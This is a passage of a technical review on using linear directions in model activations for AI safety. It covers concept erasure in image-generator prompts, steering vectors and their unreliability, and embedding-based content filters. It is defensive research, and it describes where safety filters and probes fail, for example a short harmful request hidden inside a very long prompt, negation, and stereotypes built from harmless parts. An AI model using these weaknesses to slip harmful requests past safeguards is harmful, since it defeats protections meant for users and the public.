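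Their practical observation holds up better. They plotted a language model's internal vectors for benign prompts and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and found a curved boundary between the two. Linear interventions also failed against many jailbreaks. To address this, they train the model to name any harmful concept in a request before answering, which is meant to gather the information about harm into a linear subspace. This requires retraining, so a developer who wants to keep the encoder frozen can't use it.

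### Erasing concepts from image prompts

In image generation, developers can judge an erasure by the pictures instead of by a classifier. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) built *SAFREE*, which edits a prompt's embeddings before they reach the generator and changes no weights. It starts with a list of phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. Their embeddings form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the projection onto the toxic subspace they span is

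$$P_C=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}.$$

SAFREE then looks for the tokens that make the prompt harmful. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the others, and measures how far this average lies from the toxic subspace. If leaving out a token puts the average at least 1% further away than is typical for the other tokens, SAFREE treats that token as a trigger. It removes the toxic component from each trigger's embedding, then projects the result onto the space spanned by the prompt's own embeddings, so that the generator still receives something close to the original prompt. Other tokens keep their embeddings.

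The last projection can bring back some of what the first one removed. Suppose the toxic direction is (1,0), the prompt's embeddings all lie along (1,1), and a trigger token is at (1,1). Removing the token's toxic component gives (0,1). Projecting this onto the prompt's line gives (0.5, 0.5), so half of the toxic component returns.

SAFREE also adjusts how many generation steps use the edited prompt, based on how much the projection changes the embeddings. The adjustment is small, since the formula gives five steps when the embeddings don't change and seven when they turn by 90 degrees. Another component weakens features in the picture itself that are linked to the harmful tokens.

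Yoon and colleagues report that SAFREE produced 22% less unsafe content than other training-free methods across five sets of prompts. It cut unsafe output by 48% on the generator SDXL and by 47% on Stable Diffusion 3. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the projection achieved alone.

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), a system from Alibaba, changes both the choice of subspace and the strength of the projection. A small classifier first uses the prompt's embeddings to grade it for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. InGuard blocks the worst prompts, leaves harmless ones unchanged and edits those in between. Its 34 English and Chinese terms fall into three groups, with 13 for pornography, 11 for gore and 10 for the characters. It projects out only the groups that match the prompt's labels, so a prompt about blood doesn't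 lose anything related to Snow White.

InGuard also edits borderline tokens partially, rather than fully or not at all. It reverses the order of SAFREE's two projections, so a fully edited token has no toxic component left. In the example, the token would end up at (0,1).

The team compared this editing step with SAFREE on five recent image generators, using the prompts that InGuard's classifier had flagged. They used a vision-language model to judge the pictures. The table shows how many unsafe pictures became safe, and how many of the flagged prompts were harmless but had the meaning of their safe picture changed.

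| Generator | Made safe, SAFREE | Made safe, InGuard | Harmless but changed, SAFREE | Harmless but changed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

InGuard's version did better on both measures for every generator. Part of the lead may come from tuning, because the team set its sensitivity separately for each generator and type of harm. The comparison also can't show which change helped most.

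Even so, between 32% and 70% of the unsafe pictures stayed unsafe after InGuard's projection. This is strong evidence that projecting out a list of terms doesn't erase a concept for an image generator. Neither list-based method meets the condition of Belrose and colleagues' theorem, since a subspace built from harmful phrases need not contain the difference between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless one. Some of the failures may also have a different cause. Both methods leave many tokens unedited, and because each token's vector depends on its context, those tokens may have carried the harmful content into the picture.

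*InGuard* also reports that 97.9% to 98.8% of requests ended safely with its complete system, compared with 44% to 57% without any safeguard. The complete system blocks some prompts outright, which counts as a safe result, and has a detector that stops generation midway if the emerging picture looks unsafe. It interfered with 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for two conventional filters, one on the prompt and one on the finished picture.

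Whether a safeguard appears to preserve picture quality depends on the measure. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that retrain the text encoder. One of them, DES, scored better than the original generator on FID, which compares the overall look of generated and real pictures, and only slightly worse on CLIPScore, which compares each picture with its prompt. But its score fell by 6.2% overall, and by 13.0% for prompts about food, on TIFA, which uses specific questions to check a picture's objects, colours and counts. A prompt for three golden retrievers may still produce an attractive picture of dogs, but with the wrong number or breed.

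Yousaf and colleagues found that the drop was largest where retraining had moved the embeddings of different prompts closer together. SAFREE and InGuard don't retrain the encoder, but projection also removes differences between embeddings. If the embeddings of two prompts differ only along an erased direction, the generator receives the same input for both, whether or not the difference was harmful.

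## Does steering a model along a direction show that the direction is the concept?

Steering tests whether a model's output depends on a direction, whereas erasing the direction shows how much of the concept lies elsewhere in the vectors. Researchers add the direction to the vectors inside a working model and check whether the output changes as expected for that concept. A filter that only scores text doesn't need this test, but a developer might hope that successful steering proves a direction represents violence rather than something that accompanied violence in the word pairs.

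### How contrastive activation addition works

The standard way to build and apply a steering vector is contrastive activation addition. Braun used it on multiple-choice questions about how an AI assistant behaves. One question tests whether the assistant prefers a smaller, faster reward by offering it 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun gave the model each question twice, once followed by the letter of the impatient answer and once by the letter of the patient one, so the two texts differ only in that letter. At that letter, Braun recorded the output vector of layer 13 of 32. Subtracting the patient vector from the impatient one and averaging over 250 questions gave the steering vector $s$, which is a difference of means.

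To steer the model, Braun added a multiple of this vector to the same layer's output at every step of generation, changing $a$ to $a+\lambda s$. A positive $\lambda$ should make impatient answers more likely, and a negative one less likely.

The method goes back to 2023, when Turner and colleagues built a vector from a single pair, "Love" minus "Hate", and used it to make a model's text more positive. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs and steered Llama 2 chat models on seven behaviours, including flattery and making things up. Steering worked best at the middle layers, and adding large multiples of the vector made the text worse. Researchers have since linked many other behaviours to directions, including refusal in chat models.

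### What steering adds to a probe, and what it can't show

Ermellino and colleagues evaluated the altered vectors only with the probe, which is circular. Steering a generator avoids this because the altered vector passes through the model's remaining layers, and the resulting text is evaluated by something other than the probe.

Venhoff and colleagues tested steering on three reasoning models, using 50 new tasks. Adding their vector for uncertainty made the models express doubt more often, and subtracting it made them express doubt less often. They chose the layer for each vector by estimating where adding it would change the next token most, and skipped early layers whose vectors mostly reflected particular words. The results are good evidence that the directions influence the text, but they don't show that the models became less certain, because a vector that only made phrases like "I'm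 not sure" more likely would have had the same effect.

Successful steering also doesn't identify a unique direction. A small steering vector changes an output score $m$, such as the model's preference for a violent word over a peaceful one, by about

$$\Delta m\approx\lambda\,(g\cdot s),$$

where $g$ lists how much $m$ rises for a small increase in each coordinate. Every vector with the same dot product with $g$ has the same effect. Suppose the output depends only on the first of three coordinates, so that $g$ is (1,0,0). The vectors (1,3,0) and (1,0,3) then steer equally well, although their cosine is only 0.1. Most of each vector has nothing to do with the output.

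A direction that steers well can also be incomplete. If $g$ is (1,1,0), increasing either of the first two coordinates makes the output more violent, so steering along the first works. But a filter that scores texts by the first coordinate would miss every text whose violence shows up only in the second. Conversely, a direction can detect a concept well but have no effect on the output, as in the earlier example of the résumé model.

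### How often steering backfires

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately. Steering hardly changed some behaviours, and some vectors had the opposite of their intended effect. Much of this happened because vectors pushed the model towards a particular answer word or position, and simple changes to the training data didn't fix it. Vectors also generalised less well when they were meant to make a model do something it doesn't normally do, which is often why people steer models.

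An average can hide this problem. Suppose a vector raises the target behaviour by 1 but also raises the answer "Yes" by 2, whatever the question. The total effect is 3 when "Yes" is the answer that matches the behaviour and −1 when "No" is. If the two cases are equally common, the average effect is 1, even though the vector works against the behaviour on half of the questions.

Braun investigated why the behaviours differed, using the same Llama 2 model and 36 behaviours as in the earlier test of how many pairs a direction needs. The behaviours covered topics including personality, politics and dangerous tendencies such as a willingness to manipulate people. Braun tested each behaviour's vector on 500 new questions and measured how much it raised the logit of the answer matching the behaviour relative to the other answer. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting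 scores into probabilities.

Steering helped on average but backfired on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Depending on how Braun had phrased the training prompts, the average gain on the six most steerable behaviours was 2.1 to 3.2 logits, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by roughly 8 to 23. On the six least steerable, steering backfired about half of the time, and some prompt styles had a negative average effect.

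### Agreement between the pairs as a warning sign

Braun found that steering had larger effects and backfired less often for behaviours whose training pairs scored high on either of two measures. The first was agreement between the pairs, measured as the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The second was how well the steering direction separated positive examples from negative ones, measured with the discriminability index, which is the distance between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical standard deviation. If both groups' scores are bell-shaped and equally spread out, an index of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and an index of 2 to 0.92.

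For any direction built from pairs, it is easy to check how closely the pairs' differences agree. One convenient measure is the average length of the differences divided by the length of their average. This ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and it grows as they cancel each other out. It is 1.04 for the two violent pairs in the invented encoder. In Braun's data, it was about 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable.

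If the differences have similar lengths, their average cosine with the steering vector is 1 divided by this ratio. That is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least steerable. The typical cosine between two differences is roughly the square of that, or about 0.25 for the most steerable behaviours and below about 0.06 for the least. Even the most steerable behaviours therefore seem to have less consistent pairs than gender, where the typical cosine between two differences was 0.5, though the gender pairs came from static word vectors.

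This also explains why Braun's directions settled after fewer pairs for the more steerable behaviours. If the typical cosine between differences is 0.06, a direction from 100 pairs should have a cosine of about 0.94 with the reference direction from 500 pairs, which fits the values given earlier.

With only a few pairs, the check can make unrelated differences appear to agree. Each difference is part of the average it is compared with, so $n$ unrelated differences each have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their average. That is a negligible 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.32 for ten, so ten meaningless pairs would appear to agree better than the pairs for Braun's least steerable behaviours. Comparing each difference with the average of the others solves this, because unrelated differences then have an expected cosine of about zero.

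High agreement doesn't guarantee a good direction either. Braun also put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question. With these prompts and no answer letter, directions from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most behaviours, but they steered no better. Each pair's difference probably included the difference between its two instructions, which many pairs would share. A developer who gives all the harmful examples the same opening would get the same misleading agreement. The check is therefore more useful for comparing concepts in the same format than for choosing a format.

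LDA and logistic regression separated a behaviour's examples almost perfectly even when the difference of means separated them poorly. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun fitted and tested both methods on the same 1,000 vectors. With 4,096 coordinates per vector, near-perfect separation of those vectors is almost inevitable.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction doesn't represent the behaviour well. The evidence is a correlation across 36 behaviours in one model, so another property of the behaviours could cause both the low agreement and the poor steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, adds that the findings may not apply to methods that do more than add a constant vector.

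### Different directions for the same behaviour

Braun built seven steering vectors for every behaviour by varying whether the training prompts ended with an answer letter, began with an instruction, and included five worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between prompt styles. Yet no style was clearly better than the others, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one style was usually easy to steer with the rest.

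The vectors differ partly because Braun recorded some when the model was about to produce the answer letter, and others when the letter was already in the prompt and the model was about to produce whatever followed it. The vectors from the three prompt styles that combined an answer letter with an instruction, examples or both were the most alike, with cosine similarities of 0.61 to 0.86.

Very different vectors can work equally well because, as explained earlier, only the part of a vector that the output responds to matters. Braun interprets the vectors as different linear approximations of one non-linear representation. The results for individual questions make it doubtful that the vectors are interchangeable. The success of many pairs of styles correlated at more than 0.8 across behaviours, but much less across individual questions, where the style with only worked examples correlated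 negatively with many of the others. So two vectors can both steer a model towards impatience on average but work on different questions.

A direction that makes a model more violent may not be the right one for a safety filter to score texts with. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 would rank a set of texts almost independently, unless the texts differ mostly along the small component the vectors share.

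### Detecting a concept and producing it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for both detecting concepts and steering with them, using 500 concepts and two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They computed a direction for each concept from 144 short texts, half of which contained the concept. The detection test included harder negative examples that used a related word in a different sense, much like safety-adjacent text.

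In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering vector, chose the one that scored best on half the instructions and tested it on the other half.

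| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference of means and the linear probe were equally good at detection, but the difference of means was more than twice as good at steering. Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than either. The difference of means averaged 0.239 at steering, and the lowest score above zero is 1, so at most 24% of its steered answers earned any points overall. For the probe, at most 10% did.

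A probe can detect a concept well and steer badly because the best direction for reading a concept isn't necessarily the best one for adding it. In the earlier example, the best way to read harm was to subtract the second coordinate, sport, from the first. Adding that direction, (1,−1), to a text's vector would make it more harmful but also less about sport. Adding the difference of means, (2,0), would change only the harm.

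These results are compatible with Braun's finding that better separation goes with better steering, because Braun compared different behaviours using one method, while Wu and colleagues compared different methods on the same concepts. A concept that a model represents clearly can be easier both to detect and to steer, even if detection and steering work best with different directions.

The direction trained for both tasks scored 0.543 on steering, so a low score for the difference of means doesn't prove that a concept has no usable direction. The high detection scores also call for some caution, because counting words alone gave an AUC of 0.914, probably because many of the concepts were close to single words and a language model had written the positive examples. A category like violence is likely to be harder to detect.

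Wu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders did worse than the difference of means on both tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the features had poor labels. They relabelled features using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". Each feature was given the tag whose posts most often activated it. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. The best features then steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as light fine-tuning, but less well than prompting.

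Jørgensen and Hansen had also selected features for their likely effect on the output, but dropping this step made little difference. Features that detected a topic well therefore usually steered towards it too. This fits the distinction between reading and adding a concept, because a sparse autoencoder learns one direction for detecting each feature and another for adding it back. Jørgensen and Hansen see successful steering as a way to confirm that a feature's label is right rather than an accident of the dataset. It rules out many wrong labels, but a general sport feature could also pass a test for baseball if steering towards sport often made the model write about baseball.

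### Steering image generators

Steering an image generator is closer to what a safety filter is for, since we can see in the picture whether the harm is gone. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 2,300 pairs of safe and unsafe image prompts in 23 subcategories. In one pair, both prompts describe a spiderweb tattoo on an elbow, and the unsafe one puts a swastika in the centre. They used 90% of the pairs to steer two recent generators, Z-Image and Infinity, in the second half of each generator's text and image components.

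The paper that introduced Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT) compares it with three other ways of moving an activation. The difference of means adds the same vector to every activation. Linear-ACT scales each coordinate and then shifts it, and an affine map can also mix the coordinates. CAT uses a small neural network to compute a different shift for each activation. The network learns to move each unsafe activation to its safe partner and, in the best version, to leave safe activations where they are. A constant vector can't do both, because it shifts safe and unsafe activations equally.

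An image classifier judged the pictures from unsafe test prompts. For harmless prompts, the team used a CLIP score to measure how well each picture matched its caption (higher is better). The table shows the best setting for each method.

| Method | Unsafe, Z-Image | CLIP, Z-Image | Unsafe, Infinity | CLIP, Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
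| Linear-ACT | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| Affine map | 8.7% | 0.25 | 3.5% | 0.10 |
| CAT | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that linear steering often ruins harmless pictures, but in their results the two methods that rescale activations caused most of the damage. At one setting, Linear-ACT produced no unsafe pictures on Infinity, but its CLIP score was 0.07, which they describe as essentially noise. The plain difference of means lowered the CLIP score by only 0.01 on either generator and removed well over half of the unsafe pictures, though it failed in some simple cases, such as leaving a swastika in a tattoo.

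On the 230 unsafe test prompts, Z-Image produced 16 unsafe pictures with CAT and 22 with the difference of means, a gap that could easily be chance. Infinity produced 11 with CAT and 28 with the difference of means, a much clearer advantage. The team repeated the experiment with sexual content alone and concluded that even a single category is too complex for linear steering. But on Z-Image, this result rests on about two unsafe pictures for CAT and three for the difference of means. On Infinity, CAT halved the unsafe rate compared with the difference of means, but its CLIP score fell to 0.22.

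CAT can also include a gate, which applies the shift only when an activation looks unsafe. In the invented encoder, a gate at the threshold of 3.9 would leave the peaceful scenes unchanged instead of shifting them to −3.6. But the description of surgery scores 4.8, so CAT would still shift it to −0.2. A gate is a filter, so it has the same problems of coverage and selectivity.

Most of CAT's benefit seems to come from training the network to leave safe activations unchanged, rather than from the gate. With the strictest gate, the unsafe rate on Z-Image was 34.8% for every method, slightly higher than without steering, so the gate almost never allowed steering. CAT's best result on Z-Image used no gate, and its best result on Infinity used a simple gate from earlier work rather than one of the team's own.

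The effect of steering also depends on where it is applied. A direction in the text encoder can be enough to control one generator but nearly useless for another. On Z-Image, applying CAT only to the text encoder reduced the unsafe rate to 2.2%, lower than the rate from steering the whole generator, with a CLIP score of 0.32. On Infinity, steering only the text encoder left the unsafe rate at 30.4%.

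*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* introduces SafeDIG, a method that trains a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences between matched safe and harmful prompts, and tries to predict the best place in the generator to intervene. It then moves activations towards the autoencoder's reconstruction or away from its harmful features. The team learned the features from six categories of harm and adapted them to sexual content with a few examples.

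| Generator | Unsafe pictures, before | Unsafe pictures, after | Prompts with an unsafe picture, before | Prompts with an unsafe picture, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 24.7% | 11.5% | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.7% | 25.7% | 77.8% | 55.4% |

SafeDIG roughly halved the share of unsafe pictures. The last two columns count prompts that produced at least one unsafe picture in ten attempts, which is more relevant if users can retry. With SafeDIG, more than a third of prompts still did so on FLUX and more than half on Stable Diffusion. SAFREE lowered the share of unsafe pictures to 36.8% on Stable Diffusion but raised it to 30.1% on FLUX.

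These results show that differences between matched prompts contain information that can be used to make a generator safer. They are weaker evidence about single directions, because SafeDIG uses many learned features instead of adding one vector.

In a separate comparison on FLUX, the team steered one part of the generator at a time. Steering the text encoder reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 24.7% to 20.5% and barely changed their general look. Steering the middle layers, where text and image information mix, reduced the share to 18.9% but changed the pictures more. Steering the late layers barely changed the share, at 24.4%, and the proportion of prompts with at least one unsafe picture rose from 54.0% to 60.1%.

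## How well does a direction work as a safety filter?

Blocking a prompt is simpler than steering a generator, because a filter needs only a score and a threshold. Developers have built several filters on frozen encoders. Some only measure how similar a text or picture is to a prohibited concept, while others also subtract its similarity to something harmless, as a direction built from pairs does.

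### Similarity or difference?

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion uses similarity alone, and it checks the finished picture rather than the prompt. It embeds the picture with CLIP's image encoder and computes the cosine similarity to 17 fixed concept vectors, each with its own threshold. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the software replaces the picture with a black one. If the picture is close enough to any of three further vectors, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds by 0.01. The developers published the vectors without saying what they stood for. Rando and colleagues found in 2022 that the 17 concepts were all sexual, so the checker ignored violence and gore.

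In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) compare the prompt with a list of prohibited concepts. Raw similarity works poorly because the other words in a prompt also affect its vector, so they train a small network on top of the generator's frozen text encoder. For each concept on the list, the network gives more weight to the tokens related to that concept, such as "murdered" in "a man gets murdered" when the concept is "murder". The filter blocks the prompt if the resulting vector is close enough to any concept on the list.

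Latent Guard uses contrastive pairs only in training. A language model wrote 32,528 harmful training prompts around 578 concepts, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harm. In one rewrite, a man "gets kissed" instead of being harmed. Training moves each harmful prompt towards its concept and the harmless rewrite away from it. The running filter compares prompts only with the prohibited concepts, so an operator can add a concept, such as the name of a newly elected president, without retraining.

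Similarity to a concept also reflects whatever harmful and harmless texts have in common. In the invented encoder, the average violent scene is at (4, 5, 1.5). The two violent scenes have cosines of 0.97 and 0.98 with it, and the description of surgery has 0.93. The cosines with the difference between violent and peaceful scenes, (3, 4, 0), are 0.96 and 0.94 for the violent scenes and 0.82 for surgery. Subtracting the peaceful scenes widens the gap between surgery and the nearest violent scene from 0.05 to 0.12.

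Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, use a difference, but with many reference points instead of two averages. They embed labelled safe and unsafe texts with the small frozen encoder BGE-small, group each set into up to 300 clusters, and keep the centre of each cluster as an anchor. To score a new text $q$, they measure how far it is from a set of anchors $A$ with

$$U(q;A)=-\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a\in N_k(q,A)}e^{(q\cdot a-1)/\tau}\Big),$$

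where $N_k(q,A)$ contains the $k=10$ anchors most similar to the text. With $\tau=0.05$, an anchor with a cosine of 0.9 counts about seven times as much as one with a cosine of 0.8. The safety score is the text's distance from the unsafe anchors minus its distance from the safe ones.

With a single anchor on each side, the formula gives $U(q;\{a\})=1-q\cdot a$, and the safety score becomes

$$(1-q\cdot a_{\text{unsafe}})-(1-q\cdot a_{\text{safe}})=q\cdot(a_{\text{safe}}-a_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

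If each anchor is the average of its set, this is the projection onto the difference of means, apart from its sign and scale. More anchors let the boundary between safe and unsafe text bend.

On ToxicChat, a collection of user messages to a chatbot, HoloAegis wrongly flagged 10.8% of the harmless messages at a threshold that caught 90% of the toxic ones. A filter that only measured cosine similarity to toxic examples wrongly flagged 34.7% at the same detection rate. This supports using a difference rather than similarity alone, although some of the improvement may come from averaging examples into anchors.

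### HoloAegis against larger models

Li and colleagues also compared HoloAegis with two guard models, ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion), on the same test texts. The table shows the AUC of each.

| Test set | HoloAegis | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| HarmBench | 0.987 | 0.340 | 0.789 |
| XSTest | 0.625 | 0.798 | 0.982 |

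HoloAegis matched WildGuard on ToxicChat and did much better on HarmBench. But it used labelled examples from each benchmark, which the guard models didn't have. The HarmBench result is also suspect because the harmless texts presumably came from another dataset, so the anchor scores may partly reflect differences between the datasets rather than harm. ShieldGemma's AUC of 0.340 is worse than guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to its definition of harm, which doesn't cover things like phishing and copyright violations.

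XSTest is the most relevant of the three for a filter that has to leave safety-adjacent text alone, because it includes harmless prompts that sound alarming. HoloAegis did only slightly better than guessing on it, and its AUC fell from 0.731 with 30 anchors to 0.625 with 300. Li and colleagues conclude that geometry alone can't distinguish such prompts from harmful ones. That seems too strong, since Tsatsos's linear probes on language models did much better on types of XSTest prompt left out of their training. HoloAegis may instead be limited by its small encoder or its anchors.

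*HoloAegis* also reports AUCs for separate kinds of harm: 0.960 for sexual content, 0.895 for violence, 0.885 for hate and harassment, and 0.798 for illegal acts. Li and colleagues suggest that more varied categories are harder to separate, and illegal acts combined five quite different subcategories. A developer could use how varied a category is to guess in advance whether it needs something stronger than a direction.

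The anchors take up 3.2 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for WildGuard, though HoloAegis also needs its encoder. Scoring one text took 10.6 milliseconds, including 0.15 milliseconds for the comparison with the anchors. If a system already computes the embedding for another purpose, the filter adds almost no time or memory.

### Why most flags are wrong

A filter's usefulness depends on how common harmful text is, which AUC doesn't take into account. Suppose an image generator receives a million prompts, of which 0.5% are harmful, and 5% of the rest are safety-adjacent. Suppose its filter has the same error rates as the linear classifier in *Keep It CALM*.

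| Kind of prompt | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5,000 | 94.5% | 4,725 |
| Safety-adjacent | 49,750 | 27.0% | 13,433 |
| Other harmless | 945,250 | 3.4% | 32,138 |

The filter catches 4,725 harmful prompts but also flags 45,571 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the prompts it flags are harmful. It blocks about one in 22 harmless prompts, which would soon annoy regular users of the generator.

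The result is only an illustration because it assumes this traffic mix and uses error rates from single words and short phrases. Full prompts could be easier to classify because they give more context, or harder because they contain more unrelated material. The classifier also had more training data than a direction built from a few pairs would have.

If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are harmful, $t$ the share of these that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

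$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Catching more of the harmful prompts would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if the filter caught all 5,000, only 10% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the overall false-alarm rate would have to fall from 4.6% to below 0.5%. If the rate stayed at 4.6% and only 0.05% of prompts were harmful, about 1% of the flags would be correct.

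Safety-adjacent text is the hardest to classify, but ordinary text produces most of the false alarms here because there is much more of it. If the false alarm rate for safety-adjacent prompts fell from 27.0% to 3.4%, only 12% of flags would be correct, compared with 25% if the rate for ordinary prompts fell from 3.4% to 0.1%. A developer therefore needs to test a filter on a large sample of ordinary prompts as well as on difficult cases.

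A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through. The increase depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless texts overlap, and they overlapped heavily for Kadadekar's matched responses.

### What a single score misses

Reducing a text to one vector and then to one number causes some mistakes, such as mishandling negation. If an encoder averages one fixed vector per word, a text's score is the average of its words' scores. "Violent, not peaceful" and "peaceful, not violent" contain the same words, so they get the same score whatever direction the filter uses. A transformer encoder can distinguish the phrases, but only if it learned to during training.

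CLIP's training seems not to have taught it to handle negation well. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud et al., 2025) tested CLIP and similar models on about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical images. The models had to find pictures that matched a description saying something was absent, or choose the correct caption when some captions said that an object wasn't there. They often did no better than chance. Training CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negation improved its results on both tasks, but the encoder is then no longer frozen.

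A filter that misses negation may block "a street with no blood on it". This may be less of a mistake than it seems if the image generator uses the same encoder, because the generator may also miss the "no" and draw the blood.

A prompt can also be harmful when no single concept in it is prohibited. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) studies hateful image prompts that contain no slur but pair a group of people with an object or action to form a stereotype, such as Muslims with weapons.

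An additive score can sometimes detect a combination by giving each part half of the score it needs to reach the threshold. This fails when different groups have different stereotypes. Suppose that group A with object 1 is a stereotype, and so is group B with object 2, while the swapped pairs are harmless. If each part adds a fixed amount to the score, then

$$(s_A+s_1)+(s_B+s_2)=(s_A+s_2)+(s_B+s_1).$$

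The two harmful pairs have the same total score as the two harmless ones, so no threshold can flag both harmful pairs without also flagging a harmless one. Contextual encoders can do more than add, but there is no particular reason to expect a direction built from explicit slurs to capture what they compute about a combination.

To detect such prompts, Kaippilly Mana and colleagues use a database of 49 concepts, most of them groups of people, with lists of slurs and coded terms. They add 31 patterns, each with a subject, an action and an object. They wrote seven by hand and extracted the rest from collections of hate speech.

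The method was tested on 1,000 prompts, of which 400 were explicitly harmful, 400 were implicitly harmful or harmful only in combination, and 200 were harmless. It was compared with SAFREE, which projects out a subspace of prohibited phrases, and SLD, which steers the generator away from a description of unsafe content. A small language model also rewrote the prompts. The table shows how many harmful prompts each method detected.

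| Method | Explicit harm | Implicit or combined harm |
|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 81% | 34% |
| SLD | 84% | 41% |
| Word lists | 94% | 43% |
| Word lists and patterns | 94% | 82% |
| Language model | 89% | 71% |

Adding the patterns nearly doubled detection of implicit harm and raised the F1 from 0.41 to 0.79. The language model came fairly close, but it interfered with 82% of harmless prompts, compared with 11% for the word lists and patterns. The comparison is a little unfair to SAFREE and SLD, which are meant to change pictures, not classify prompts. Still, SAFREE's drop from 81% to 34% is to be expected from a method that looks for prohibited phrases.

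Patterns find only the stereotypes that someone has listed. When the team removed half of the word lists and patterns, the full system's F1 on implicit harm fell from 0.81 to 0.58, while its F1 on explicit harm fell only from 0.91 to 0.88.

Hateful statements without slurs raise a similar difficulty, which probably helps explain why Ermellino and colleagues' BERT probes had an F1 on implicit hate barely above that of flagging everything. The probes were also weak in languages other than English. But an encoder trained on English can still work in another language. HoloAegis used one and reached an AUC of 0.975 on 10,000 Chinese texts, some of them fraudulent, after Li and colleagues gave it Chinese anchors. Fraudulent messages may be unusually easy to recognise, so this doesn't show that the method would work for other harms. It does suggest collecting examples in each language instead of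 relying on an English direction to transfer.

### How a long text can hide a short request

The longer a text is, the more averaging its tokens can hide a harmful passage. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this at Google DeepMind while developing probes that use the internal activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some test prompts contained entire code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a harmful request of 1,000 tokens contributes only about 0.1% of the average.

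A linear probe can instead keep a running average of the token scores and use its highest value. The team also developed a more complex probe that passes each token's vector through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. The table compares these probes with directly asking Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a prompt is an attack.

| Error | Linear probe, average | Linear probe, highest running average | Complex probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
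|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

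The averaging probe did reasonably well on short prompts but missed nearly every attack in long ones. Taking the highest running average solved that problem but caused many more false alarms on long texts and conversations. The complex probe avoided most errors of both kinds, but it is not a single direction.

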